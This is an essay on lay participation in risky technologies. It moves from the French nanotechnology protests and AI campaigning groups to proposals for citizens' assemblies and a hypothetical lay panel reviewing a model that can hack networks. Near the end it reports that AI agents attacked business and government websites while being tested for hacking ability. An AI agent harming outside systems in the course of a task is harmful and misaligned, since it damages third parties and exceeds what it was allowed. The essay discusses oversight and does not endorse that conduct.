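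The best-known opponent was Pièces et Main d'œuvre ("Parts and Labour", or PMO), a small group from Grenoble. Public bodies there had invested €193 million in Minatec, a large nanotechnology centre, between 2002 and 2005, and had made the main decisions without a public debate. PMO had been publishing pamphlets against the project since 2004, so an invitation to discuss nanotechnology in late 2009 seemed to come too late.

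Three days before the Grenoble meeting, Pièces et Main d'œuvre (2009) explained why it would not attend. It argued that nanotechnology, like nuclear power and genetically modified crops, could not be managed, so rules at the margins would never satisfy the group. It also quoted a motto it attributed to France Telecom, "Faire participer, c'est faire accepter" ("getting people to take part is getting them to accept"). On this view, attendance counts as consent whatever a critic says there, because the organisers can later say they heard every side.

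Protesters whistled and shouted to stop the meetings. In Lyon the organisers moved the debate to another room and asked the audience to follow it online. In Marseille they refused to let known protesters in, so others in the hall asked how public the debate was. At Orsay somebody vandalised the room, and the session took place without an audience, as CosmeticsDesign's *France’s public nano-debate suffers from continued protests* (2010) reported. Organisers had cancelled two other debates by January, according to Technology Law Source's *The French Nanotech Debates* (2010). Chemistry World's *Protestors have caused the public to be banned from nanotechnology debates* counted nine that had gone ahead. It could not establish that PMO organised the disruption, though the group's websites seemed to encourage it.

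The protesters were partly right about the purpose of the debate. Catherine Larrieu, the ecology ministry official responsible for the subject, later said that it was also meant to show companies what to expect, because they did not want to spend ten years developing a product that would then be banned or boycotted. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Espoirs et malheurs de la démocratie sanitaire* reports that she thought other messages had got through as well.

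People who did attend also raised questions unrelated to selling products. They were astonished to learn that more than 1,000 products already contained manufactured nanoparticles, and alarmed that research into the particles' toxicity had barely begun, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *La balle dans le camp de l'État*.

Neither side can claim much credit for what followed. A law of August 2009, passed before the first meeting, had already set compulsory declaration of nanoparticle substances as a goal. A decree of February 2012 then required companies to declare those they produce, import or distribute. The debate may have helped keep the government committed to that goal.

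The disruption kept the government from claiming that the country had calmly discussed nanotechnology and accepted it. It probably also brought press coverage, which the organisers counted among the debate's benefits. But it shut out people who had come to ask questions. PMO did not claim to have slowed the technology. In *Révélations : le véritable bilan de la CNDP-Nanos en exclusivité* (Pièces et Main d'œuvre, 2010), it called the debate a fiasco and added that nanotechnology was advancing all the same.

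A boycott gives a group leverage only if the other side needs it to take part. Belgium's nuclear waste agency needed a willing town, but French laboratories could keep working whether or not anyone turned up in Lyon.

### What have the AI campaigns won?

PauseAI began in the Netherlands in May 2023 and now has volunteers in many countries. It wants an international treaty to halt the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers know how to make them safe and keep them under democratic control. No government has agreed to such a treaty.

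PauseAI's smaller demands have got further. In June 2025 it held a mock trial outside Google DeepMind's London office, accusing the company of breaking its Seoul promises by making Gemini 2.5 Pro available without a proper safety report. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter from PauseAI making the same accusation. Google said it had kept its commitments. It had published a report some weeks after the model came out but before the protest, so neither the protest nor the letter prompted it. But the campaign did get politicians to treat a voluntary promise as something a company could break.

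Anthropic's delay of its next training run looks closer to what PauseAI wants. But the company had other reasons for the delay, including security and employees' concerns, so campaigners can't take credit for it without evidence that protest played a part.

ControlAI, which started in London in 2023, works mostly by persuading legislators. Its staff brief them individually, and its website helps supporters write to their representatives. It wants binding rules for the most powerful AI systems and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules. The government had promised legislation of that kind in 2024 but had not yet introduced a bill. This support is progress for a young organisation, though the parliamentarians are mainly asking the government to keep its promise. ControlAI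 is also more a professional advocacy group than an association of lay people, so its access is weak evidence of how a volunteer group would fare.

Dryzek's argument helps explain the difference between the large and small demands. States need to protect themselves from cyberattacks and biological weapons, so campaigners can present testing and security rules as something the government already wants. A long pause conflicts with economic growth and, unless rival countries stop too, with national security as most governments understand it. If the theory is right, campaigners will find it easier to enter government when they ask for testing and security rules, and will need much more outside pressure to win a long pause. A serious accident could change this by making a pause look necessary for security.

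### Power over the building

Local opponents of data centres have won far more concrete victories than either campaign. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, counted 142 groups in 24 American states that opposed data centres between May 2024 and March 2025. It estimated that local opposition had blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed another $46 billion. These totals depend on developers' announced plans, and a delayed project may still go ahead. Opposition is also rarely the only reason a project stalls.

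Individual cases are easier to check:

- In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data centre called Project Blue. The developer then pursued the site through the surrounding county.
- In the same month a Virginia judge cancelled the rezoning for a huge complex in Prince William County because officials had not given proper public notice.
- In September Google withdrew a proposal in Indianapolis just before a council vote it was likely to lose.
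- In October Microsoft dropped a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected, and said it would look for another one nearby.

In Gamson's terms, Indianapolis was pre-emption, because the residents got what they wanted without a seat on any official body. They had a hearing, a vote and councillors who would answer to them at the next election.

Planning law gives residents this power because it deals with land. A council can consider noise, traffic, water, building height and whether the site should stay farmland. It generally can't refuse permission because a model run there might help someone make a weapon. The company can also train the same model in another county or country. Local power over the land itself is limited too. When Saline Township in Michigan refused to rezone farmland for a data centre in 2025, the developer sued, and the township settled within weeks. The settlement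 included money for farmland preservation and fire services, and the site became part of OpenAI's Stargate building programme.

Most of these residents worry about electricity bills, water and noise, and some would presumably welcome the same data centre fifty miles away. Many local refusals could still slow AI development by making computing power scarcer. In December 2025, more than 200 environmental groups asked Congress for a national moratorium on new data centres. But a shortage of data centres slows harmless medical models as much as dangerous ones, and companies decide which models to run in the data centres they have.

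### Do the two routes help each other?

Many campaigners believe that movements need people both inside and outside official processes. Outsiders make it harder for officials to refuse, and insiders turn that pressure into a specific demand. Hunold and Dryzek (2002) argue in *Green Political Theory and the State* that the right mix depends on the kind of state a movement faces.

The best evidence for combining participation in official processes with outside pressure comes from the American chemical weapons dialogue. The Army had reason to take that dialogue seriously because protest had already influenced Congress. In Groningen, by contrast, there is little sign that the dialogue table and the court case strengthened each other.

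Groups that join official processes and groups that stay outside can also undercut each other. In France, protesters who shouted down the meetings denied people who shared some of their fears a chance to ask questions. In the United States in 1993, several large environmental groups, including the National Wildlife Federation, supported the North American Free Trade Agreement after the government added an environmental side deal. The Sierra Club and Friends of the Earth still opposed it. The government could then tell undecided members of Congress that environmentalists were on its side, and the House passed the agreement by 234 votes to 200. The supporters had won the side deal by using up the opposition's bargaining power, without the opponents' consent.

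Groups can reduce this danger by agreeing beforehand what the insiders may accept on everyone's behalf. An insider group also needs to be able to leave and explain why, as the environmental groups in South Copeland did in July 2026. An organiser has much less reason to bargain with a group that it knows cannot realistically leave.

Many AI campaigners have so far worked outside official processes, with hardly any lay people inside who could use the pressure they create. The insiders who might use it are mostly company employees. For example, an OpenAI researcher who wants to stop a release has a stronger case if managers also expect protests and questions in parliament. Nobody has shown publicly that such pressure has yet determined whether a model was released, and the researcher may want something quite different from what the protesters want.

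## Could lay people be given real power over frontier AI risk?

No government or company has given lay people a seat with power over a frontier model, which is partly why AI campaigners have few lay people inside official processes to work with. In recent years several writers have proposed such seats, from a national council chosen by lot to a global assembly. Whether they would work depends partly on how far experience with older technologies applies to AI. Nuclear waste is a useful comparison because some communities had a real right to refuse it.

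### Is a frontier model anything like a waste repository?

| | Waste repository | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Host community | The agency needs a particular place and usually seeks its consent | A data centre needs a site, but the company can choose another one |
| Legal point of refusal | Siting decisions and licences, years before any waste arrives | The EU can act against a model; US powers are in dispute |
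| Time | Decades, while the waste stays in storage | Often only weeks or months before a release |
| Access to information | Geology and engineering, mostly publishable | Test results that may help attackers or competitors |
| Money for independent experts | A fee on nuclear electricity in Sweden, agency budgets in Belgium | Mostly contracts with the companies under assessment |
| Reach of harm | Mainly local, but for many thousands of years | Possibly worldwide, and soon |

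The biggest difference from nuclear waste is that frontier AI has no host community whose consent developers need. Dessel could bargain because Belgium's waste agency had almost nowhere else to go, whereas an AI developer that loses a site in Tucson can look in the next county. A large market is the closest thing AI has to a host community. Companies want to sell to the EU's 450 million people and to the US government, so both can set conditions that no town could.

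The European Commission can already ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. US law is less clear. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the US government could already require companies to slow down "with essentially no further preparation". A reader objected that no law allows this and that passing one would take too long. This matters to lay people because an institution can share the power to refuse a model with them only if it has that power itself.

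Spent nuclear fuel can sit in casks for decades, so a waste agency can wait for a town willing to take it. But an AI company that waits loses sales and may fall behind its rivals. A lay body that could impose even a short delay would therefore have considerable leverage. That leverage also gives companies a strong reason to prevent anyone from creating such a body.

Access to information is a harder problem with AI than with nuclear waste, but the quality of the evidence differs less than it seems to. Sweden's nuclear waste company has to predict how copper will behave for 100,000 years, and AI evaluators have to predict from a limited set of tests how a model will behave among millions of users. Researchers told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that such tests often can't predict this accurately. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, called it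 "a mess" to extend the tests from single models to groups of AI agents.

Sweden's funding of critics would be much easier to copy than a town's veto. Evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they assess, as Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports. In September 2026 California passed laws to set standards for evaluators' organisations and create a registry of evaluators. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 researchers and others, says evaluators should control what they publish and accept no payment that depends on their findings. A fixed fee would meet the payment condition, but a company could still decline to renew the contract of an evaluator it disliked. Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*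 (2026) therefore proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. A levy on the computing power that companies use for training could pay for it, much as Swedish reactor owners pay into the waste fund. Some of the money should go to critics as well as testers, because testers don't necessarily speak for the people at risk.

Many of the people at risk from either technology have no say. For a repository, most of them haven't been born yet, and for a frontier model, they include billions of people in countries that don't regulate any developer. In Cumbria, the result depended on whether the borough or the county made the final decision. With AI, any boundary smaller than the world excludes someone who could be harmed, and no elected body represents the whole world.

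Cambridge is probably a better precedent for AI than any of the waste towns, because its council could ban the research even though it didn't control the only suitable site. A legislature could give itself the same power over AI and have a lay board decide what to demand.

### Could a world assembly make a slowdown believable?

*Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) made a general case for involving randomly chosen citizens in decisions about AI. Hélène Landemore is a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang led the ministry behind Taiwan's assembly on fake adverts. In September 2026, after Dario Amodei had called for slower AI development, Landemore and Tang applied the idea to the pace of development. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposes an assembly that would represent the diversity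 of humanity and be independent of companies and national governments.

Landemore and Tang describe two linked races, one among American companies and one between the United States and China. Company leaders and officials use the second race to argue against binding rules for the first, because China might win if America slowed down. Many people see this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing whatever the other does. Landemore and Tang think it is closer to a stag hunt, an idea from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but if any of them leaves to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, the stag escapes. A hunter who trusts the others does best by staying.

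In this comparison, the stag is a slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the hare is the temporary lead that a country or company gets by racing alone. If the comparison is right, the players need assurance that the others are slowing down too, but nobody has to force them to slow down. According to Landemore and Tang, that assurance requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe.

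Some invented numbers illustrate how much depends on the choice of game. Each number is the value a government places on an outcome.

| The government's choice | If its rival slows down | If its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 4 | 0 |
| Race, in a stag hunt | 2 | 2 |
| Race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 |

In the stag hunt, slowing down is the better choice if the government thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same, because its expected payoff, 4 times that probability, is then more than the 2 it would get from racing. A trusted report that raised the probability from 40% to 80% would change the decision. In the prisoner's dilemma, the government would get 5 from racing and 4 from slowing down even if it were certain that its rival was slowing down, so no witness's report could change its decision to race.

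Landemore and Tang reply that a temporary lead isn't worth having if the race might ruin everyone, including whoever is ahead. A government that believed this would be in a stag hunt. But Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026) reports that President Trump dismissed the warnings as exaggerated. Amodei himself wants democratic countries to slow down only as far as America's lead over China allows. Someone who doubts the danger and values the lead will act as if in a prisoner's dilemma, even if the danger is real. An assembly might change that person's mind about the danger, but persuading them takes longer and is less certain than assuring a willing government that others will cooperate.

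The assembly couldn't do the verification either. Its members would depend on inspectors to tell them what was happening inside a Chinese or American laboratory. Large data centres are hard to hide, but a satellite picture doesn't show which model a company is training inside one. The Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*, a fiercely partisan attack on an international slowdown, overstates the difficulty when it claims that nobody could inspect progress in China.

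An assembly could usefully decide who inspects and by what standard. Landemore and Tang point out that a rival government has little reason to trust evaluators whom companies engage to apply the companies' own thresholds. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have also faced political attacks over their ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI risk. If an assembly chose the evaluators and set the thresholds, their findings might be harder to dismiss as the work of one company or one faction.

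The United States and the Soviet Union verified their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles without lay witnesses. Each sent its own inspectors to the other's sites and trusted their reports. An assembly would probably be more useful to countries and citizens without their own inspectors. It could tell them publicly that a government had broken its word, though a government that considered the lead in AI decisive might accept the embarrassment.

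### Should AI companies run the consultation?

In August 2026 Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, had proposed a quicker process in three tiers:

1. AI chatbots would ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and what it should never be allowed to do. Models would turn the answers into a draft "constitution" within months.
2. People would discuss and revise the draft with one another online, with AI as the facilitator.
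3. Local and national assemblies, ideally combined with referendums, would feed into a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the text.

No court could enforce the result. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments often violate but which campaigners can use against them. She expects those who refuse to take part to lose credibility, and perhaps access to shared safety research or chips. Cutting off chips would be up to the governments and companies that control the supply, and they might well keep selling.

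Landemore starts with the companies because nobody else has comparable reach. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in one week. Landemore's questions are more open than those in the companies' earlier exercises. One asks, "What do you want this technology to do for you, if anything?", which allows a person to answer that they want nothing from it.

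However, the companies would then decide how that answer appears in the draft. Their models would choose the follow-up questions, group the replies and write the summary. Landemore admits this is a problem. She cites an Economist investigation that compared 25 models with the World Values Survey and found that they often showed more extreme values than the average person in the 88 countries surveyed. She suggests having several models argue with each other to leave a record of rejected positions, but concedes that a few companies would still control the models.

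A huge number of replies wouldn't make the consultation representative. People who refuse to use chatbots would be missing, and so would most people in China, where OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT. In Britain's GM debate, a much smaller survey gave a better picture of public opposition than the thousands of forms did.

The companies could still deliver the invitation if an independent body wrote the questions, held the raw answers and surveyed a random sample that included people who never use AI. Anyone could then compare the sample's answers with the models' summary. Without these precautions, the first tier would be a larger version of what companies already do, and it could delay regulation while everyone waited for the second and third tiers.

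A single consultation could also lock in opinions too early. A forum post, *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, imagines a world climate assembly in the early 1970s that ranks air pollution first and leaves climate change for later. Governments might have cited that ranking for decades. Landemore's later tiers would reduce this risk, if funded, and a permanent assembly could too. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) describes one that began in 2024 with backing from Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and others, and planned to take up AI in early 2026.

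### How much power would change hands?

A body covering a smaller territory could have more power. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a "People's AI Constitution Council" of 100 Americans, chosen to represent the country, who would serve for two years. Companies, research organisations and anyone with 100,000 signatures could submit a constitution for AI models. After three months of briefings, the council would choose three, and an AI company could sell to the federal government only if its model followed one of them.

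Frazier's council would have real leverage because companies want government contracts, much as the American Army needed Congress's money to destroy its chemical weapons. But its members would choose among constitutions that other people had written, after training from experts in government and industry. They would have no vote on whether a model should exist. A constitution that requires a model to refuse to help with cyberattacks can't also require the company to keep the model off the market if it might not obey.

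*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to compare such schemes with its "Democracy Levels", which describe how much of a decision a company or government has handed to a democratic process. The paper's example is rules on persuasion by AI, but the levels apply equally well to decisions about releasing a model.

| Level | What it would mean for a release |
|---|---|
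| L0 | The company decides alone |
| L1 | The company asks a panel for advice when it wants to, on a question it has chosen |
| L2 | The panel writes a decision that takes effect unless the company vetoes or amends it under rules fixed beforehand |
| L3 | The panel's decision is binding if it is feasible and within the panel's remit |
| L4 | The company must also convene the panel whenever a stated condition occurs |
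| L5 | Democratic bodies also decide when and how such panels meet |

Ovadya and colleagues say that Anthropic's public constitution was arguably at L1, and the other company exercises were no higher. The step from L3 to L4 is missing from most accounts of participation. At L3, a company could promise to obey a panel on every question it puts to them and then never ask about a dangerous release.

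The framework separates the quality of a process from its power. Besides power, a panel needs representative and informed members, protection from manipulation, and a record that outsiders can understand, because a badly run panel could do more harm by making binding decisions than by giving advice.

A high level is informative only if one knows which decisions it covers. A company could hand over decisions about its chatbot's tone at L5 while keeping decisions about releases at L0. Ovadya and colleagues accept that different decisions may belong at different levels. They also tell companies that democratic systems would cost them much less than reacting to regulation or losing public trust. That argument may persuade executives to try such a system, but it could equally persuade them to offer L1 in the hope of avoiding a law.

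### Should an assembly decide only about values?

Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, would have an assembly say what people value and how much risk they will accept, and judge after an emergency whether officials had acted legitimately. Specialists would diagnose technical incidents, and officials would choose the emergency response within limits that an assembly had helped to set in advance. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, would similarly have the public set values and priorities and experts work out how to implement them.

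It is mostly sensible to leave technical questions to experts and ask lay people about values. An assembly of 100 lay people isn't suited to stopping a computer worm, but its members don't need a technical degree to say how much risk they would accept for cheaper software. However, the line between values and technique isn't always clear. The Cambridge board's recommendation of a particular weakened strain of bacteria sounds technical, but its members made it because they preferred more safety to faster research. If experts can reclassify any inconvenient recommendation as technical, the assembly will be left with only the statements that nobody disagrees with.

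Later review also cannot reverse some decisions, and this limit matters more for AI than for most policies. An assembly can blame a regulator for approving a model, but if the company has published the model's files for anyone to download, nobody can recall every copy, so lay people need to judge some releases before they happen.

### Can lay people judge, and judge in time?

Critics doubt that lay people can understand the evidence. The Cambridge residents did, with help from dissenting scientists and consultants, but a panel that met only a company's staff would probably believe the staff. The evaluators' doubts about their own tests also weaken the objection somewhat. If experts can't say exactly how a model will behave, someone still has to decide whether to go ahead, and technical training doesn't settle that question.

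A stronger objection is that public panels are slow. The French climate convention took about eight months, and the Cambridge board took more than four. An AI company may want to release a model within weeks of finishing its tests. A standing panel could save much of that time because its members would already be trained and could agree on general rules before a case arrived. It would still delay some releases, occasionally including one that would have helped defenders fix their software, and supporters ought to accept that drawback openly. Anthropic put off its next training run by about six weeks without a panel, so a company might accept a month's wait.

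Some evidence must stay secret, since a detailed report of how a model broke into a network could serve as instructions. But a panel can often judge the danger from how often the attack worked, what kind of target it was, and how much help the model needed. When that isn't enough, a few members could read the confidential file under a legal duty of secrecy. English juries have heard terrorism evidence in closed court, and citizens in the American chemical weapons dialogue saw confidential parts of companies' proposals. The other members would have to trust those few, which is uncomfortable but better than trusting the company.

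Organisers can steer any panel by choosing the question, the witnesses and the summary. An independent organiser helps, as do rules that let members call their own witnesses and see which proposals the staff removed. A fully open agenda would not solve the problem. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement* predicts that, outside a few countries, most assemblies wouldn't raise AI safety unless prompted. A panel about catastrophic risk therefore has to start with a question from the organisers, and outsiders should be able to read and challenge that question before the first meeting.

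### Can a random sample bind everyone else?

The political philosopher Cristina Lafont thinks small panels of citizens shouldn't be given this power. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* she objects to asking other citizens for "blind deference" to a group that has thought about a question on their behalf. A randomly selected panel may resemble the public at first, but after several weekends with experts its members may hold views that most people don't share. Everyone else would have to obey a decision they hadn't considered, made by people they hadn't elected and couldn't remove. Lafont would rather use such panels to challenge public opinion and start a wider debate.

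One reply to the objection that nobody elected the panel is to limit its power. If it can only hold a model back for a few months, and parliament can then overrule it in a public vote, the final decision stays with people whom voters can remove. The delay would also give the rest of the country time to debate the decision. The usual reply, that people already live with decisions by unelected judges, regulators and AI executives, is true but weaker. Executives' power over AI risk is part of the complaint, so it can hardly justify another unaccountable body.

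The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy concentrates too much on random selection and deliberation. It recommends studying lasting publics and how they shape collective behaviour. This matters for AI because a company can wait for a panel to disband and then ignore its conditions, which a citizen group that still exists two years later would be able to notice.

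In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher at Syracuse University, questions the need for new bodies. He argues that wider participation overlaps with existing democratic institutions and takes time and money, which can itself be unjust because some people have much less to spare than others. He would instead make the agencies and officials who carry out collective decisions more democratic.

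Supporters of new bodies answer that the existing ones aren't working. Frazier says that Congress lacks both the capacity and the public trust to write a model's constitution. But Congress would have to create or at least fund Frazier's council, so a weak Congress is a problem for his proposal too. A panel also can't test models, inspect laboratories or collect fines. Himmelreich seems right that frontier AI needs a competent regulator first. A panel could then decide questions where expertise gives the regulator no special authority, and make it harder for companies to win the regulator over in private.

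### How would a panel review a dangerous model?

Suppose a country's law lets its AI regulator hold back a model and attaches a standing panel of lay people to the regulator. Independent testers find that a company's new model can break into well-protected computer networks without human help. This capability crosses the country's threshold for cyber risk, so the company can't release the model until the panel has reviewed it. The figures and rules that follow are invented.

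The mandate lists three possible answers: release to everyone, release only to approved network defenders, or no release for now. The third must be included from the start so that the company can't narrow the question to safeguards. The regulator's testers, not the company, must also decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. Otherwise, a company score just below the threshold would prevent the review.

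The regulator selects 101 people by lot to match the population. They serve for 18 months, with pay and training, and can't serve twice. The group's size is a compromise, because a smaller group would keep secrets better but would more often get the public's view wrong by chance. If 60% of the public would want to hold the model back after studying the evidence, a random group of 25 would have a majority for holding it back about 85% of the time, and a group of 101 about 98%.

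Long service could turn members into insiders, as it can with citizen groups on official committees. Replacing a third of the panel every six months would help, as would banning members from taking industry jobs for two years after they leave. Most people invited to serve will probably decline, so the regulator should publish how those who accept differ from those who don't.

The panel hears evidence from the testers, the company, network managers at places such as hospitals, and critics it pays from its own budget. Nine members, also chosen by lot, read the secret results and tell the others whether the public summary is fair. The panel relies heavily on the testers for this information. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Aswad's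 *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026) asks whether Anthropic's arrangements for its evaluators will produce meaningful oversight.

Company staff also need to be able to speak freely. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn of 2026, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, an engineer who fears dismissal won't tell a panel that the summary leaves something out. The law should protect anyone who gives evidence to the panel.

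The panel has 30 days, which can be extended once by 14. The 30 days start only when the regulator confirms that the file is complete, so the company gains nothing by delivering 10,000 pages in the last week. If the panel misses the deadline, the model stays unreleased and the regulator has to decide within a week. The decision goes to the regulator because an automatic release would reward the company for answering slowly, and an automatic long ban would reward opponents for dragging out the meetings.

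In this case, 58 members vote to give the model only to approved defenders for 90 days, so that software makers can repair the weaknesses it finds. The other 43 split between full release and no release. The decision binds the company and the regulator for those 90 days, which makes it a temporary L3. After that, a minister can lift the restriction by publishing reasons and winning a vote in parliament. The panel also recommends that the company pay for repairs at small hospitals. This is closer to L2, since the regulator must either adopt the recommendation as written or reject it and explain within 14 days which of the grounds listed in the law it relied on.

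The company might mislead the public by announcing that a citizens' panel has approved its model, when 43 members disagreed with the decision and the majority approved only a narrow use. The panel should publish its own statement, with the minority's reasons and any proposals that the staff ruled out. Members should be free to criticise the outcome in public as long as they don't reveal secret evidence.

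An appeal court can check whether the panel stayed within its mandate and saw all the relevant evidence, and whether any member had a conflict of interest, but it doesn't reconsider whether the risk is acceptable. The company can appeal against a restriction, and citizen groups can appeal against a release. If only the company could appeal, a regulator that wanted to avoid lawsuits would soon come to favor releases. New test results would reopen the case whichever side they helped.

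Even this panel would miss some of the most serious risks, because it reviews only releases. According to Jefferson Public Radio, AI agents carried out this year's attacks on business and government websites while they were being tested for hacking ability. A review just before release would have come too late to prevent those attacks. A company could also keep a dangerous model for its own research and never ask to release it. The law could instead require a review before training, but the panel would then have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet, relying mostly on the company's forecasts.
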